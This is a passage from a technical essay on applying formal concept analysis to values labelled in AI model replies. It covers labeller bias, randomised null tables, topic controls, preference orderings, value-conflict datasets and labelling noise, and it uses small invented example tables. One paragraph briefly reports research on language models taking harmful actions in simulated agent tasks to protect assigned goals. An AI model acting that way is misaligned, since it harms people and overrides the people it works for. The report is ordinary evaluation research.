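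The lattice also depends on the prompts and the cut-off, as described earlier. Even the form that labellers fill in can create a hierarchy. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had people label social media posts for 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's theory. To save time, labellers judged broad groups of values first, then judged the narrower values only within the groups they had marked. If a table included both levels, every narrow value would imply its broad group, whatever the posts contained.

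### Rules that come from the labeller

A lattice might contain the rule "harm reduction implies responsibility" because the model has learned to take responsibility whenever it tries to reduce harm. The rule could also come from the meanings of the English words, since most people would call reducing harm a responsible thing to do, and a labeller who marks the first value will therefore tend to mark the second.

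Definitions can have the same effect. The labelling guidelines in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) give the example that a text shows honesty if it mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. Under that definition, the sentence "I can't examine you, so please see a doctor" counts as honest as well as cautious. The guidelines also include a warning that a follow-up question might count as engagement, curiosity, an attempt at personalization, or some combination of these.

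An analyst could test for such overlap by deleting the warning from a sample of cautious replies and having them labelled again. If the honesty labels disappear along with the caution labels, both were based on the warning. If the honesty labels remain, the rule connects two separate features of the reply, which supports the rule.

The labeller is often another language model, and its mistakes can follow a pattern. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked for the main value in each. The models chose the correct value 68% of the time and had it in their top three 89% of the time. For some pairs of values, the models mistook one for the other more often than the reverse.

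| Correct value | Value the models chose | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

These models had to choose one main value. A labeller that can mark several might add benevolence wherever a text expresses concern for all of humanity, which would put the rule "universalism implies benevolence" in the table. Changing the labeller could change the rule, because models differ in how often they confuse the two values. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 86% of the time, and stronger models may do better. But ordinary replies are probably harder to label, because two models had already agreed on the label of every text in this test.

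Agreement among several models only partly protects against questionable labels. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, five models voted on which values lie behind survey questions. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the more obvious choice.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either, because people disagree. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 labels from 1,079 people. The rank correlation was about 0.20 between two people's labels and 0.17 between GPT-4o's labels and a person's. For example, the people who labelled a post about invisible disabilities all agreed that it expressed concern for all people, but disagreed about whether it expressed humility. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used 4,503 of the same posts and found that a model's labels were closer to the average of several people's labels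 (a typical error of 1.45) than one person's labels were (1.74). These results are compatible because averaging removes individual quirks, but this also means that a table of averages may not match how any particular reader sees the replies.

Agreement can be much higher on a different task. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between two people judging whether a value was present in a text. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.62 between people and the model-based labeller.

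For a lattice, agreement about rules matters more than agreement about single cells. The analyst should have people and a model label the same replies, build a table from each set of labels, and compare each rule's confidence across the two. Having the model judge each value in a separate request would also help, because marking one value then can't influence the next. A rule is probably one labeller's habit if it appears only when one model fills in the whole row at once, and probably isn't if its confidence stays about the same across all the tables.

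Even perfect agreement would only establish which values people see in a reply. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how well texts from two datasets matched their own thoughts, and compared the answers with the values those people reported in a questionnaire. Only 5% of the texts from one dataset and 10% from the other appealed to people in a way that matched the original labels. The labels could still be right, because a text can express tradition without appealing to traditional people. But the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a model whose replies express caution values caution in any deeper sense.

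### Random tables with the same totals

Chance is easier to rule out. Researchers studying patterns in yes/no data often compare the real table with a *null model*, a collection of random tables that share some of its basic features. Felde and Hanika proposed this for formal concept analysis in *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018), because it's hard to know whether a pattern means anything without such a comparison.

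The row and column totals are the natural features to keep. Gionis, Mannila and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, do this by repeating exchanges like the one between r1 and r5. If $k$ shuffled tables are drawn, the p-value for a rule is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled tables in which the rule does at least as well}}{k + 1}.$$

Column and row totals both matter, because common values often occur together by chance and a long reply can express many values. Gionis and colleagues illustrate the effect of row totals with two tables of 120 rows. In both tables, the same two columns share crosses in 60 rows. In the first table, those rows are ordinary. The overlap averaged 52.4 in 1,000 shuffled versions and never reached 60, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the second table, nearly every cell in those rows is full. The shuffled overlap averaged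 63.2, so 60 is slightly less than expected. A test that used only the two columns would give the same result for both tables.

They also counted the groups of two or more items that often occur together in real data, before and after shuffling.

| Data | Frequent groups | Average after shuffling | Share of original groups that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket purchases | 1,384 | 1,616 | 88% |
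| Students' courses | 9,687 | 442 | 4% |
| Fossils found at sites | 2,828 | 267 | 5% |
| Clicks on a news site | 1,436 | 5,645 | 72% |

Most of the supermarket patterns follow from the totals alone, but most of the course and fossil patterns don't. Shuffling the news site data created many more groups, which suggests that readers of some pages tended to avoid others. Value labels could resemble any of these datasets, and nobody seems to have checked which.

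The six replies are few enough to test exactly. Including the original, 341 tables have the same row and column totals. "Caution implies honesty" holds in 84 of them (25%) and "honesty and warmth imply autonomy" holds in 96 (28%), so neither rule is surprising on its own. Both hold in only 21 (6%), but that figure is misleadingly low because the two rules were chosen after looking at the table.

Counting concepts is a weaker test. *Null Models for Formal Contexts* (Felde, Hanika and Stumme, 2020) compares ten real tables with random ones of the same density. A textbook table about living things and water has 19 concepts, while the random tables average 28 with a standard deviation of nearly 7, so the difference could easily be chance. A table of medical diagnoses has 88 concepts, while the random ones average 5,749. Part of that gap may come from the table's temperature scale, whose crosses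 depend on one another by design. A table of associations among dolphins has more concepts than the random ones, 282 against 227, so structure doesn't always make a lattice smaller.

The choice of null model matters too. Researchers once thought there was a general relation between the number of concepts in a table and the number of rules in its canonical basis. Borchmann and Hanika (2016), in *Some Experimental Results on Randomly Generating Formal Contexts*, traced it to the way the random tables were generated. Coin-toss tables, for example, almost never have some rows with two crosses and others with seven, though a mix of short and long replies might produce roughly that pattern.

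Having many values means testing many rules. The 339 values in Anthropic's study allow 114,582 rules of the form "one value implies another". If all of them were due to chance, about 5,700 could still have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of rules. With $k$ shuffled tables, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(k+1)$, so reaching the corrected level would take about 2.3 million tables. Another option is to choose a few rules using half of the replies and test only those on the other half. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) also reports that there is no proven guide to how many exchanges make a table random enough. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) requires the totals to be right only on average.

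A rule is evidence for the method if it has far fewer exceptions in the real table than in the shuffled ones, after correcting for the number of tests. If the shuffled tables contain about as many rules of the same strength and support, the lattice adds no information beyond the totals.

### Controls for topic and the user's values

A rule can pass this test and still come from the mix of prompts, for example if r1, r2 and r3 are replies to medical questions and r4, r5 and r6 come from personal conversations. An analyst can control for this by exchanging crosses only between replies on the same topic, which leaves each value's total within each topic unchanged.

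The only possible tables are then the original and one in which r1 and r3 have swapped rows. Both rules hold in both tables. All the medical replies are honest and only medical replies are cautious, so every cautious reply must be honest. That rule is still true of these replies, but there is no evidence that caution and honesty are connected except through the topic. To test for another connection, the analyst would need cautious replies on other topics, or medical questions likely to draw less honest replies.

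Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues developed this kind of control in *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2009). In their small example, with nine rows and eight columns, six combinations of two to four items looked significant when the shuffles kept only the totals. None did when the shuffles also preserved a division of the rows into two clusters. The method could also keep the frequency of known pairs fixed, and when they did this for two of the pairs, the four larger combinations stopped being significant. For value labels, fixing the pair frequencies would show whether a rule with three values adds anything to the rules with two.

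The user's own values need a similar control. Huang and colleagues found that when Claude strongly supports users, it tends to express values such as community building and personal growth in response to similar ones. If users who care about community usually care about growth too, Claude's replies could link the two values only because Claude follows the user. Anthropic's later study labelled the values in users' messages by the same process, so an analyst with that study's table could restrict exchanges to conversations that match on both topic and user values.

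If a rule beats these restricted shuffles, topic and user are poor explanations for it. If it does no better than they do, it may only describe what people ask about. Very small groups can leave almost no crosses to exchange, as with the six replies, and then the test can't distinguish between these cases.

### Predictions about new replies

Some concepts depend heavily on which replies happened to be collected. *Stability* measures this. For a concept with extent $A$ and intent $B$, it is the share of subsets of $A$ that still have exactly $B$ in common:

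$$\text{stability}(A,B) = \frac{|\{X \subseteq A : X' = B\}|}{2^{|A|}}.$$

The concept with replies r2, r3 and r6 and the values honesty and autonomy has a stability of 0.625, because five of the eight subsets of its replies qualify. *Fast Generation of Best Interval Patterns for Nonmonotonic Constraints* (2015) treats the most stable concepts as likely to be features of the phenomenon rather than accidents of the dataset. But a labeller's habit affects old and new replies alike, so the concepts it creates can be very stable.

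Predicting new replies is a more demanding test. The analyst would write down the rules, collect replies to new prompts and have a different labeller mark them. The rules should then predict the labels better than the overall frequencies do. Suppose one rule is that cautious replies are honest, and 80% of all the new replies are honest. If caution and honesty were unrelated, about 80 of 100 cautious replies would be honest, give or take four. If 95 are honest, the rule has passed despite five exceptions. If 81 are, its perfect record in the first table was probably luck or a feature of the old prompts or labels.

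The competing methods should make predictions from the same data. If clustering or a simple list of pairwise frequencies predicts the missing labels just as well, the rules may still be real, but they don't justify using a lattice.

### A hierarchy trained into a model

None of these tests measures how many real rules the method misses. The planted rules described earlier would help here, and training could embed them more deeply than instructions do. The nearest precedent is *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, which uses prompts and training to induce chosen values and then measures what the models express. A test of lattices would also have to plant relations between the values.

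One way to test this would be to train two copies of the same model on replies in which each value is equally common. In the first copy's training data, every cautious reply is also honest. In the second's, caution and honesty are unrelated. An analyst who doesn't know which copy is which would give both the same prompts, label their replies with the same labeller and build a lattice for each. A rule that appears in both lattices may come from the labeller, the prompts or the original model.

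People would first have to check that the training had worked, because Han and colleagues found that only 11.25% of GPT-4o's replies meant to reflect a particular value did so by their measure.

With ten such pairs and different planted rules, an analyst guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Success with few false rules would be strong evidence for the method. The method would be seriously undermined if the analyst did no better than chance on rules that readers could see in the replies.

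Some of the planted rules should need two values in the premise, since an analyst could find "caution implies honesty" with a simple table of pairs. Among the six replies, autonomy appears in three-quarters of the honest ones and two-thirds of the warm ones, but in every reply that is both. If the lattice can't recover such rules, or recovers them only with many false ones, the analyst might as well use the table.

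## Can implications and missing combinations be read as dependencies and conflicts?

If "caution implies honesty" passes all of these tests, it is a real regularity in how the model writes. It still doesn't show that the model is cautious because it is honest, or that it puts honesty first.

Obiedkov's *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts* gives the example of a restaurant with five set lunches, where the only lunch with ice cream also has pumpkin soup and vegetables. On this menu, ice cream therefore implies soup and vegetables, but the soup doesn't cause the ice cream and isn't a reason to order it. The implication describes the menu, so it holds whether a diner loves ice cream or hates it.

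### Causes, reasons and ranks

At least three mechanisms could produce "caution implies honesty", and all of them would put the same crosses in the table. The model might give warnings only when it has decided to be frank. Deciding to warn someone might make it franker. Or caution and honesty might both come from something else, such as training on the way good doctors talk.

To tell them apart, an analyst has to change the model's behaviour. The analyst could instruct the model to be less truthful and check whether the warnings disappear too. If they do, caution probably depends on honesty. If the warnings stay, the rule fails, and honesty was never necessary for caution. The analyst could also instruct the model to warn people more often and check whether its replies become franker. Neither experiment fully isolates one value, because an instruction can change more than its target, as Han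 and colleagues found with obedience.

The rule doesn't rank the two values either, but it can show that the model didn't put caution ahead of honesty when the two conflicted. A cautious but dishonest reply to such a prompt would have put caution first, and the rule means that no such reply occurred. In those cases the model put honesty first, served both values or served neither. This inference works only if the analyst knows which prompts involved a conflict, and an ordinary sample of conversations may contain none.

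### Values that never meet

Two values conflict when serving one means giving up some of the other. Many pairs of values never occur together simply because both values are rare, so a missing pair doesn't by itself show a conflict. If two values are independent and occur in shares $p$ and $q$ of $N$ conversations, they should occur together in about $Npq$ conversations, and the chance that they never do is about $e^{-Npq}$. The table below applies this to the 309,815 conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study.

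| Share of conversations with each value | Conversations with each value | Expected meetings | Chance of no meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,098 | 31 | practically zero |
| 0.3% | 929 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 310 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.04% | 124 | 0.05 | 95% |

If two values each occur in 1% of conversations but never appear together, chance is a very unlikely explanation, whereas at 0.1% each, chance alone would most likely produce no overlap. The study's 339 values form 57,291 pairs. If an analyst checks them all and corrects for the number of tests, two equally common values must each occur in about 0.67% of conversations, or roughly 2,080, before their never appearing together counts as evidence against chance.

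This problem is much worse for the earlier list of 3,307 values. Three-quarters of its values are rarer than those in the last row of the table, so in over half of all pairs, both values are that rare. A lattice built from that list would contain millions of missing combinations that aren't evidence of conflict.

Huang and colleagues used a measure that handles this problem better than a search for empty cells. To see which values went with which tasks, they compared each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ expected under independence:

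$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p)(1-q)}}.$$

This *adjusted residual* is usually between −2 and 2 when only chance is at work and the expected count isn't too small. The same formula works for pairs of values. If two values never occur together, the residual is −5.6 when each has a frequency of 1%, but only −0.6 when each has a frequency of 0.1%. The residual can also detect values that occur together less often than expected. If the two values at 1% occurred together 15 times instead of the expected 31, the residual would be −2.9, even though a single joint occurrence is enough to break a rule that they never occur together.

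Even a large negative residual may have nothing to do with conflict. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Suppose each occurs in 1% of conversations, but only on its own topic. Ignoring topics, one would expect 31 meetings. To take topics into account, the analyst calculates the expected count within each topic and adds the results:

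$$E = \sum_t \frac{n_{A,t}\, n_{B,t}}{n_t},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of conversations on topic $t$, and $n_{A,t}$ and $n_{B,t}$ are the numbers that express each value. Here every term is zero, so the absence of meetings is exactly what the topics predict. Nothing prevents a historian from setting healthy boundaries.

Near-synonyms can also look like conflicting values in a lattice. The labeller in the 2025 study chose its own words, so it might have left out "precision" if it had already written "accuracy". The 2026 study reduces this risk because its labeller marked every value on the shorter list as present or absent.

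### Conflicts that bring values together

A conflict can also make two values appear together more often, because a good reply to a hard question usually acknowledges both sides. The kind but frank reply about a poem, r7, got crosses for both honesty and warmth, even though the model had to trade some of one for the other.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the user asks for an opinion of a bad poem. The model shows both honesty and warmth in 60 of these, only honesty in 25 and only warmth in 15. In the other 900 conversations, honesty and warmth each occur 90 times and occur together 9 times, as chance would predict. Across all 1,000, honesty occurs 175 times and warmth 165 times, so chance would predict about 29 conversations with both. There are 69, more than twice as many, even though the two values conflict in every poem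 request.

Values that are in tension can also occur together. Anthropic found that replies with more warmth tend to have less rigor, but noted that Claude can express both in the same conversation. A lattice of that study's labels would therefore probably not contain a rule that warmth excludes rigor, even though the tension between them is strong enough to define one of the study's four main axes.

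### Exclusions and either-or rules

Standard implications can't state that two values never occur together. Osswald and Petersen (2002), in *Induction of Classifications from Linguistic Data*, describe two further types of rule. An *exclusion* states that no object has a certain set of attributes. An *either-or rule* states that every object with certain attributes also has at least one attribute from a list. In symbols,

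$$a \wedge b \to \bot \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \to b \vee c,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", possibly both, and $\bot$ is a condition that nothing meets.

Each type of rule removes points from the hierarchy. For the six replies, the effect is as follows.

| Rules allowed | Rules added | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | caution → honesty; honesty, warmth → autonomy | 10 |
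| Also exclusions | caution and warmth never occur together | 9 |
| Also either-or rules | every reply is honest or warm; every honest reply is cautious or respects autonomy | 6 |

The exclusion removes point 10, which has all four values and no replies. The either-or rules remove points 1, 2 and 3, because no reply has exactly their values. That leaves one point for each reply. The rules now fit the table perfectly, but the general groups "honesty" and "autonomy" have disappeared.

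Osswald and Petersen call this overfitting. When they applied every valid either-or rule to eight German nouns and their endings, they got a flat hierarchy, with no noun above or below another, that was little more than the original table. They suggest adding an either-or rule only for a point that has no name in the diagram, and only after looking for an object with exactly that point's attributes. For point 1, for example, the analyst would look for a reply that expresses none of the values, such as one that just gives a train time, before accepting that every reply expresses at least one.

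An exclusion needs the same care as any other missing combination. For German nouns, grammar can justify it, since Osswald and Petersen treat the values of a feature such as gender as incompatible. "Caution excludes warmth" has no such support. Caution appears in two of the six replies and warmth in three, so random placement would keep them apart one time in five.

### A table of choices

In a table about value priorities, each row is a choice between conflicting values, and the attributes record which value the model upheld and which it set aside. Here are six invented choices by one model.

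| Situation | Upheld | Gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a poem | honesty | warmth |
| Feedback on a business plan | honesty | warmth |
| A grieving user who is drinking more than usual | warmth | caution |
| A user who is excited about quitting a job | warmth | caution |
| A teenager asking how dangerous a drug is | caution | honesty |
| A parent asking how likely a rare illness is | caution | honesty |

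In the last two cases, the model overstated the danger to keep someone safe. Written as a formal context, the table has six attributes, such as "honesty upheld" and "honesty gave way", and each row has two crosses.

Missing combinations are much more informative here than in a table of replies. No row has both "warmth upheld" and "honesty gave way". The design included two conflicts between these values, so honesty was upheld over warmth both times. The number of conflicts should be reported with the exclusion, because the same combination would be missing if the two values had never been tested against each other. The table also contains the implication "honesty upheld → warmth gave way", but this is less useful because it would fail if honesty were upheld over some other value, while the exclusion would still hold.

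The three exclusions form a cycle in which honesty beats warmth, warmth beats caution, and caution beats honesty. As in the earlier example of win rates, a single ranking doesn't show the cycle, because each value has two wins and two losses and all three get the same score. Any strict order of the values contradicts at least two of the six choices. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a public dashboard that turns thousands of paired choices by each model into one ranking. Readers of any such ranking also need to know how often the choices contradict it.

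Cycles can arise by chance. A model that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With two choices per pair, the chance of a cycle without any contradictory choices falls to about 3%. The cycle in the table could also arise because the situations differ. The model may value honesty most in feedback, warmth in personal troubles and caution in health. The analyst could add the topic as an attribute, then test all three conflicts on the same topic. If the cycle disappears, the model has different priorities for different topics, which a single ranking could not show either.

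Actual cycles may be rare, as Mazeika and colleagues found for outcomes in the largest models. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful actions was more severe. A single scale for goals matched the direction of 99% of the comparisons, and one for harms matched 98%. Many of these comparisons were probably easy, since the items ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

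Conflicts in which the model could keep a goal only by doing harm were harder to predict. The two scales together explained over half of the variation in conflicts held out from the fitting. So knowing how much a model cares about each side helps predict its choice, but doesn't fully determine it.

Jaipersaud and Creager also show why the table needs a place for replies that don't settle the conflict. They split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

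$$\text{harmful share} = \text{resolved share} \times \text{harmful share of resolved cases}.$$

In their simulations of AI agents at work, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never resolved the conflict, and less from refusals. Counting only criticisms could hide a similar difference in feedback on poems. A model that criticises the poem in 10 of 100 replies and praises it in 90 clearly favours warmth. If it instead criticises the poem in 10, praises it in 10 and asks what kind of feedback the user wants in 80, the count of criticisms is the same, but the model has shown no preference.

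### Formal concept analysis of preferences

One can add an order to an ordinary table of replies instead of recording winners and losers. *Modeling Preferences over Attribute Sets in Formal Concept Analysis* (Obiedkov, 2012) introduced this idea. A *preference context* is a quadruple $(G, M, I, \le)$, where $(G, M, I)$ is a formal context and $g \le h$ means that object $h$ is at least as good as object $g$. One can then ask what preferences between objects show about preferences between attributes.

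Obiedkov defines three ways in which a set of attributes $B$ can be preferred to a set $A$:

- *Universal preference*, $A \preceq_\forall B$: every object with $B$ is at least as good as every object with $A$.
- *Existential preference*, $A \preceq_\exists B$: for every object with $A$, there is an object with $B$ that is at least as good.
- *Ceteris paribus preference*, $A \preceq_C B$: the universal condition holds for all pairs of objects that agree on every attribute in $C$. The Latin phrase means "other things being equal".

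Suppose a model can respond in four ways when asked for a frank opinion of a poem, and its choices put those responses in this order.

| Reply | honesty | warmth | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind criticism | × | × | 1 |
| Blunt criticism | × | | 2 |
| Praise | | × | 3 |
| Change of subject | | | 4 |

Honesty isn't universally preferred to warmth, because kind criticism is warm and ranks above blunt criticism, which is honest. Each value is existentially preferred to the other, since kind criticism has both and ranks first. The ceteris paribus rules are more informative. The model prefers the honest replies among equally warm ones, so $\emptyset \preceq_{\{\text{warmth}\}} \{\text{honesty}\}$ holds, and it prefers the warm replies among equally honest ones. These rules show that the model favours both values, but not which has priority.

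Priority depends on the two middle replies, which each have one value and lack the other. To describe them, one needs attributes for the absence of a value, and Obiedkov notes that a negated copy of each attribute can be added to the table. The rule

$$\{\text{warmth, no honesty}\} \preceq_\forall \{\text{honesty, no warmth}\}$$

then holds, because blunt criticism ranks above praise. If the model preferred praise to blunt criticism, this rule would fail and its reverse would hold, but all the other results above would stay the same. So would the concept lattice of the four replies, which doesn't use the order at all.

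Standard software for implications can find these rules after a change of table. Each ordered pair of replies $(g, h)$ becomes an object. For each value $m$, the new table has three attributes: "$g$ has $m$", "$h$ has $m$" and "$g$ and $h$ agree on $m$". A final attribute records whether $g \le h$. The preference $A \preceq_C B$ holds exactly when the new table has the implication

$$(A \times \{1\}) \cup (B \times \{2\}) \cup (C \times \{3\}) \to \{\le\},$$

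where the numbers stand for the three kinds of attribute in the order given. In this table, an implication really is a statement about preference, because someone put the preferences in.

The definition assumes that preference is *transitive*, so if $g \le h$ and $h \le k$, then $g \le k$. This makes all the objects in a cycle equally good, which turns the cycle into a tie. But the translation into pairs doesn't depend on transitivity, so an analyst can fill in the last column directly from the model's choices and keep any cycles they contain.

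Obiedkov also warns that the observed combinations can bias the rules. On the lunch menu, the diner prefers every lunch with vegetables to every lunch with pork, but all the pork lunches come with chocolate mousse. The diner may like pork and dislike only the combination. Likewise, if every warm reply in a test is also vague, a model that avoids those replies may be avoiding the vagueness rather than the warmth. The implications in the ordinary table show which attributes the data can't separate. Obiedkov proposes stating preferences only between the intents of formal concepts, which would replace "pork" with "pork and chocolate mousse".

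*Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) uses the similar term *preferential context* for a context that also orders its objects, but by how typical they are. This allows a rule such as "non-metals are gases" to hold as a statement about what is normal, even though carbon is a counterexample. An analyst could use such a context to state that cautious replies are normally honest, but not that a model prefers honesty.

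### Scores from 300,000 conflicts

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) have already produced a large collection of suitable conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They were looking for contradictions in model specifications, the written rules that AI companies use to train their models. Tim's rankings of values came from the same data.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This gave over 410,000 scenarios, of which they kept more than 300,000 after removing near-duplicates. In one, an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas asks whether to charge poorer customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

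Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Disagreement on a scenario was the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. A standard deviation of 1.5, which six scores of 5 and six of 2 would produce, counted as high. At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 scenarios, and models diverged strongly in more than 70,000, with some favouring a value and others opposing it.

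Because each value has its own score, an analyst can distinguish a real trade-off from a reply that serves both values. The analyst could treat scores of 4 to 6 as "upheld" and 0 to 2 as "gave way". For the internet company, four invented pairs of scores would give these results.

| Equity | Business | Result | Evidence about priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | equity upheld, business gave way | equity prevailed |
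| 2 | 5 | business upheld, equity gave way | business prevailed |
| 5 | 5 | both upheld | none |
| 1 | 1 | both gave way | none |

All twelve models answered the same scenarios, so the data also fit a three-way table, which could separate the priorities all the models share from those specific to one company's models.

The study's own "value prioritization" figures measure something different. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that set each model's reply apart from the others, and the researchers counted them in 26 groups. For example, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency. These counts show what is distinctive about each model, but not which value a model prioritizes when the two conflict.

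Some independent evidence suggests that scenarios with high disagreement involve real conflicts. Three models judged whether replies from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules. The majority of judges found fault with all five replies in 9.7% of scenarios where disagreement between the five was high, compared with 0.7% where it was low. Sometimes no reply could have satisfied every rule. For example, if a user asks for risky information that might be for research, answering can break a safety rule, and refusing can break the rule to assume good intentions.

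The data also have weaknesses as evidence of a model's priorities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are synthetic, that the values come from conversations with Claude, and that Claude models did most of the judging. A judge from another company might score the replies differently. In the test of OpenAI's rules, the three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. In the versions where the user favours one value, a model that upholds that value may just be deferring to the user. The analyst should record the user's leaning as an attribute, or start with the neutral versions.

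The real conflict may also involve a value other than the two named. For example, one request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The named values are task adherence and business optimization, but a model that insists on caveats is probably doing so out of honesty, which neither score measures.

Random pairs are a poor way to look for cycles. The 150,000 sampled pairs are less than 3% of the 5.5 million possible ones, so the chance that all three pairs in a given trio of values were sampled is about 1 in 48,000. Grouping the values would help, because the 26 groups form only 325 pairs, each covered by several hundred sampled pairs of values on average. An analyst could then check all 2,600 trios of groups for cycles, separately for each model, though a cycle between groups might only mean that different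 members of a group were competing each time.

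## How much labelling noise can a lattice tolerate?

All these ways of reading a lattice assume that the labeller put the crosses in the right cells. A single mistake can change the concepts, the rules and the missing combinations. For example, if the labeller overlooks the honesty in r2, the reply will have crosses only for caution and autonomy.

| | Correct labels | Honesty missing from r2 |
|---|---|---|
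| Number of concepts | 10 | 11 |
| Caution → honesty | holds | fails, with a confidence of 0.5 |
| Honesty, caution and autonomy together | in r2 | never |
| Basis rules with no supporting reply | 0 | 2 |

An analyst looking for conflicts might now conclude that the model can't be honest and cautious while leaving the decision to the user, although r2 does that. An error in any of seven of the table's 24 cells would break one of the two original rules. Xiong and Staab accept that a table recovered from a language model will only approximate the true one, and aim to keep the distance between them small. But here, a difference of one cell removes half of the canonical basis.

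### Exact rules in large tables

Labelling errors are more likely to break a true rule when the rule covers more replies. Suppose every cautious reply is honest, but the labeller independently misses the honesty of each one with probability $e$. If $n$ replies are cautious, the rule that cautious replies are honest has no exceptions in the table with probability $(1-e)^n$.

| Cautious replies | 0.1% missed | 1% missed | 5% missed |
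|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.605 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.741 | 0.049 | practically zero |

Labelling noise undermines the earlier plan to collect 300 cautious replies without an exception. Even if all 300 were honest, a labeller who misses honesty 1% of the time would label every one of them honest only one time in 20. The rules that hold exactly in a large, noisy table therefore tend to have little support.

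False crosses also break rules. If 98.8% of the crosses are right, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, a value with 1,000 crosses has about 12 wrong ones. A rule with that value as its premise holds only if all 12 wrongly marked conversations also have the conclusion. If the conclusion occurs in half of all conversations and is unrelated to the errors, the chance that all 12 have it is about one in 4,000.

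Errors can multiply concepts too. Ten replies that all express the same five values form a single concept. If the labeller misses five of the 50 crosses, each in a different reply and a different column, every subset of the five values becomes an intent, and one concept becomes 32. Klimushkin and Obiedkov (2010), in *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts*, observe that lattices built on noisy data tend to be large and therefore hard to interpret.

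### Rules that allow exceptions

The simplest remedy is to keep every rule whose confidence reaches some threshold $\gamma$ below 1. With $n$ cautious replies and a miss rate of $e$, a rule that is really exact passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor (1-\gamma)n \rfloor} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}.$$

For a threshold of 0.9 and a miss rate of 5%, this probability rises from 0.96 with 50 cautious replies to 0.99 with 100, instead of falling from 0.077 to 0.006.

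The threshold can't separate labelling errors from real exceptions, however. A model that is honest in 95% of its cautious replies, labelled perfectly, gives the same expected confidence as a model that is always honest, labelled with 5% misses. An analyst who has measured the labeller's error rates can correct for them on average. If the labeller misses honesty at rate $e$ and wrongly adds it at rate $f$, an observed confidence $c$ corresponds to a true share of

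$$q = \frac{c - f}{1 - e - f}.$$

With $c = 0.90$, $e = 0.05$ and $f = 0.02$, about 95% of the cautious replies are actually honest. The formula doesn't account for mistakes in labelling caution or identify which replies are the real exceptions.

Six replies are too few for this remedy. Recovering "caution implies honesty" from the damaged table would require lowering the threshold to 0.5. At that threshold, six of the 12 rules in which one value implies another would pass, including "caution implies autonomy".

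Partial rules also need a different kind of basis. Ignatov notes that Luxenburger proposed one along with the rules. It usually has one rule for each line of the diagram, leading from the upper concept's intent to the lower concept's intent. The rule's confidence is the size of the lower concept's extent divided by the size of the upper concept's extent. In the original six-reply lattice, five of these rules meet a confidence threshold of 0.6.

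| Line in the diagram | Partial rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | any reply → honesty | 4/6 |
| 1 to 3 | any reply → autonomy | 4/6 |
| 2 to 6 | honesty → autonomy | 3/4 |
| 3 to 6 | autonomy → honesty | 3/4 |
| 4 to 7 | warmth → autonomy | 2/3 |

Confidences multiply along a downward path. The path from 1 to 2 to 6 gives 4/6 × 3/4 = 1/2, the share of all replies that are honest and respect autonomy. Both steps pass the threshold, but the combined rule doesn't. *Exploration by Confidence* (Borchmann, 2013) identifies this as the main difficulty with such rules, because the ordinary theory of implications assumes that rules can be chained.

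When the sets aren't nested, chaining can fail completely. Suppose nine of ten cautious replies are honest and 90 of 100 honest replies respect autonomy, so each link has a confidence of 0.9. The nine cautious, honest replies could all be among the ten honest replies that don't respect autonomy. If the tenth cautious reply doesn't respect autonomy either, "caution implies autonomy" has a confidence of zero.

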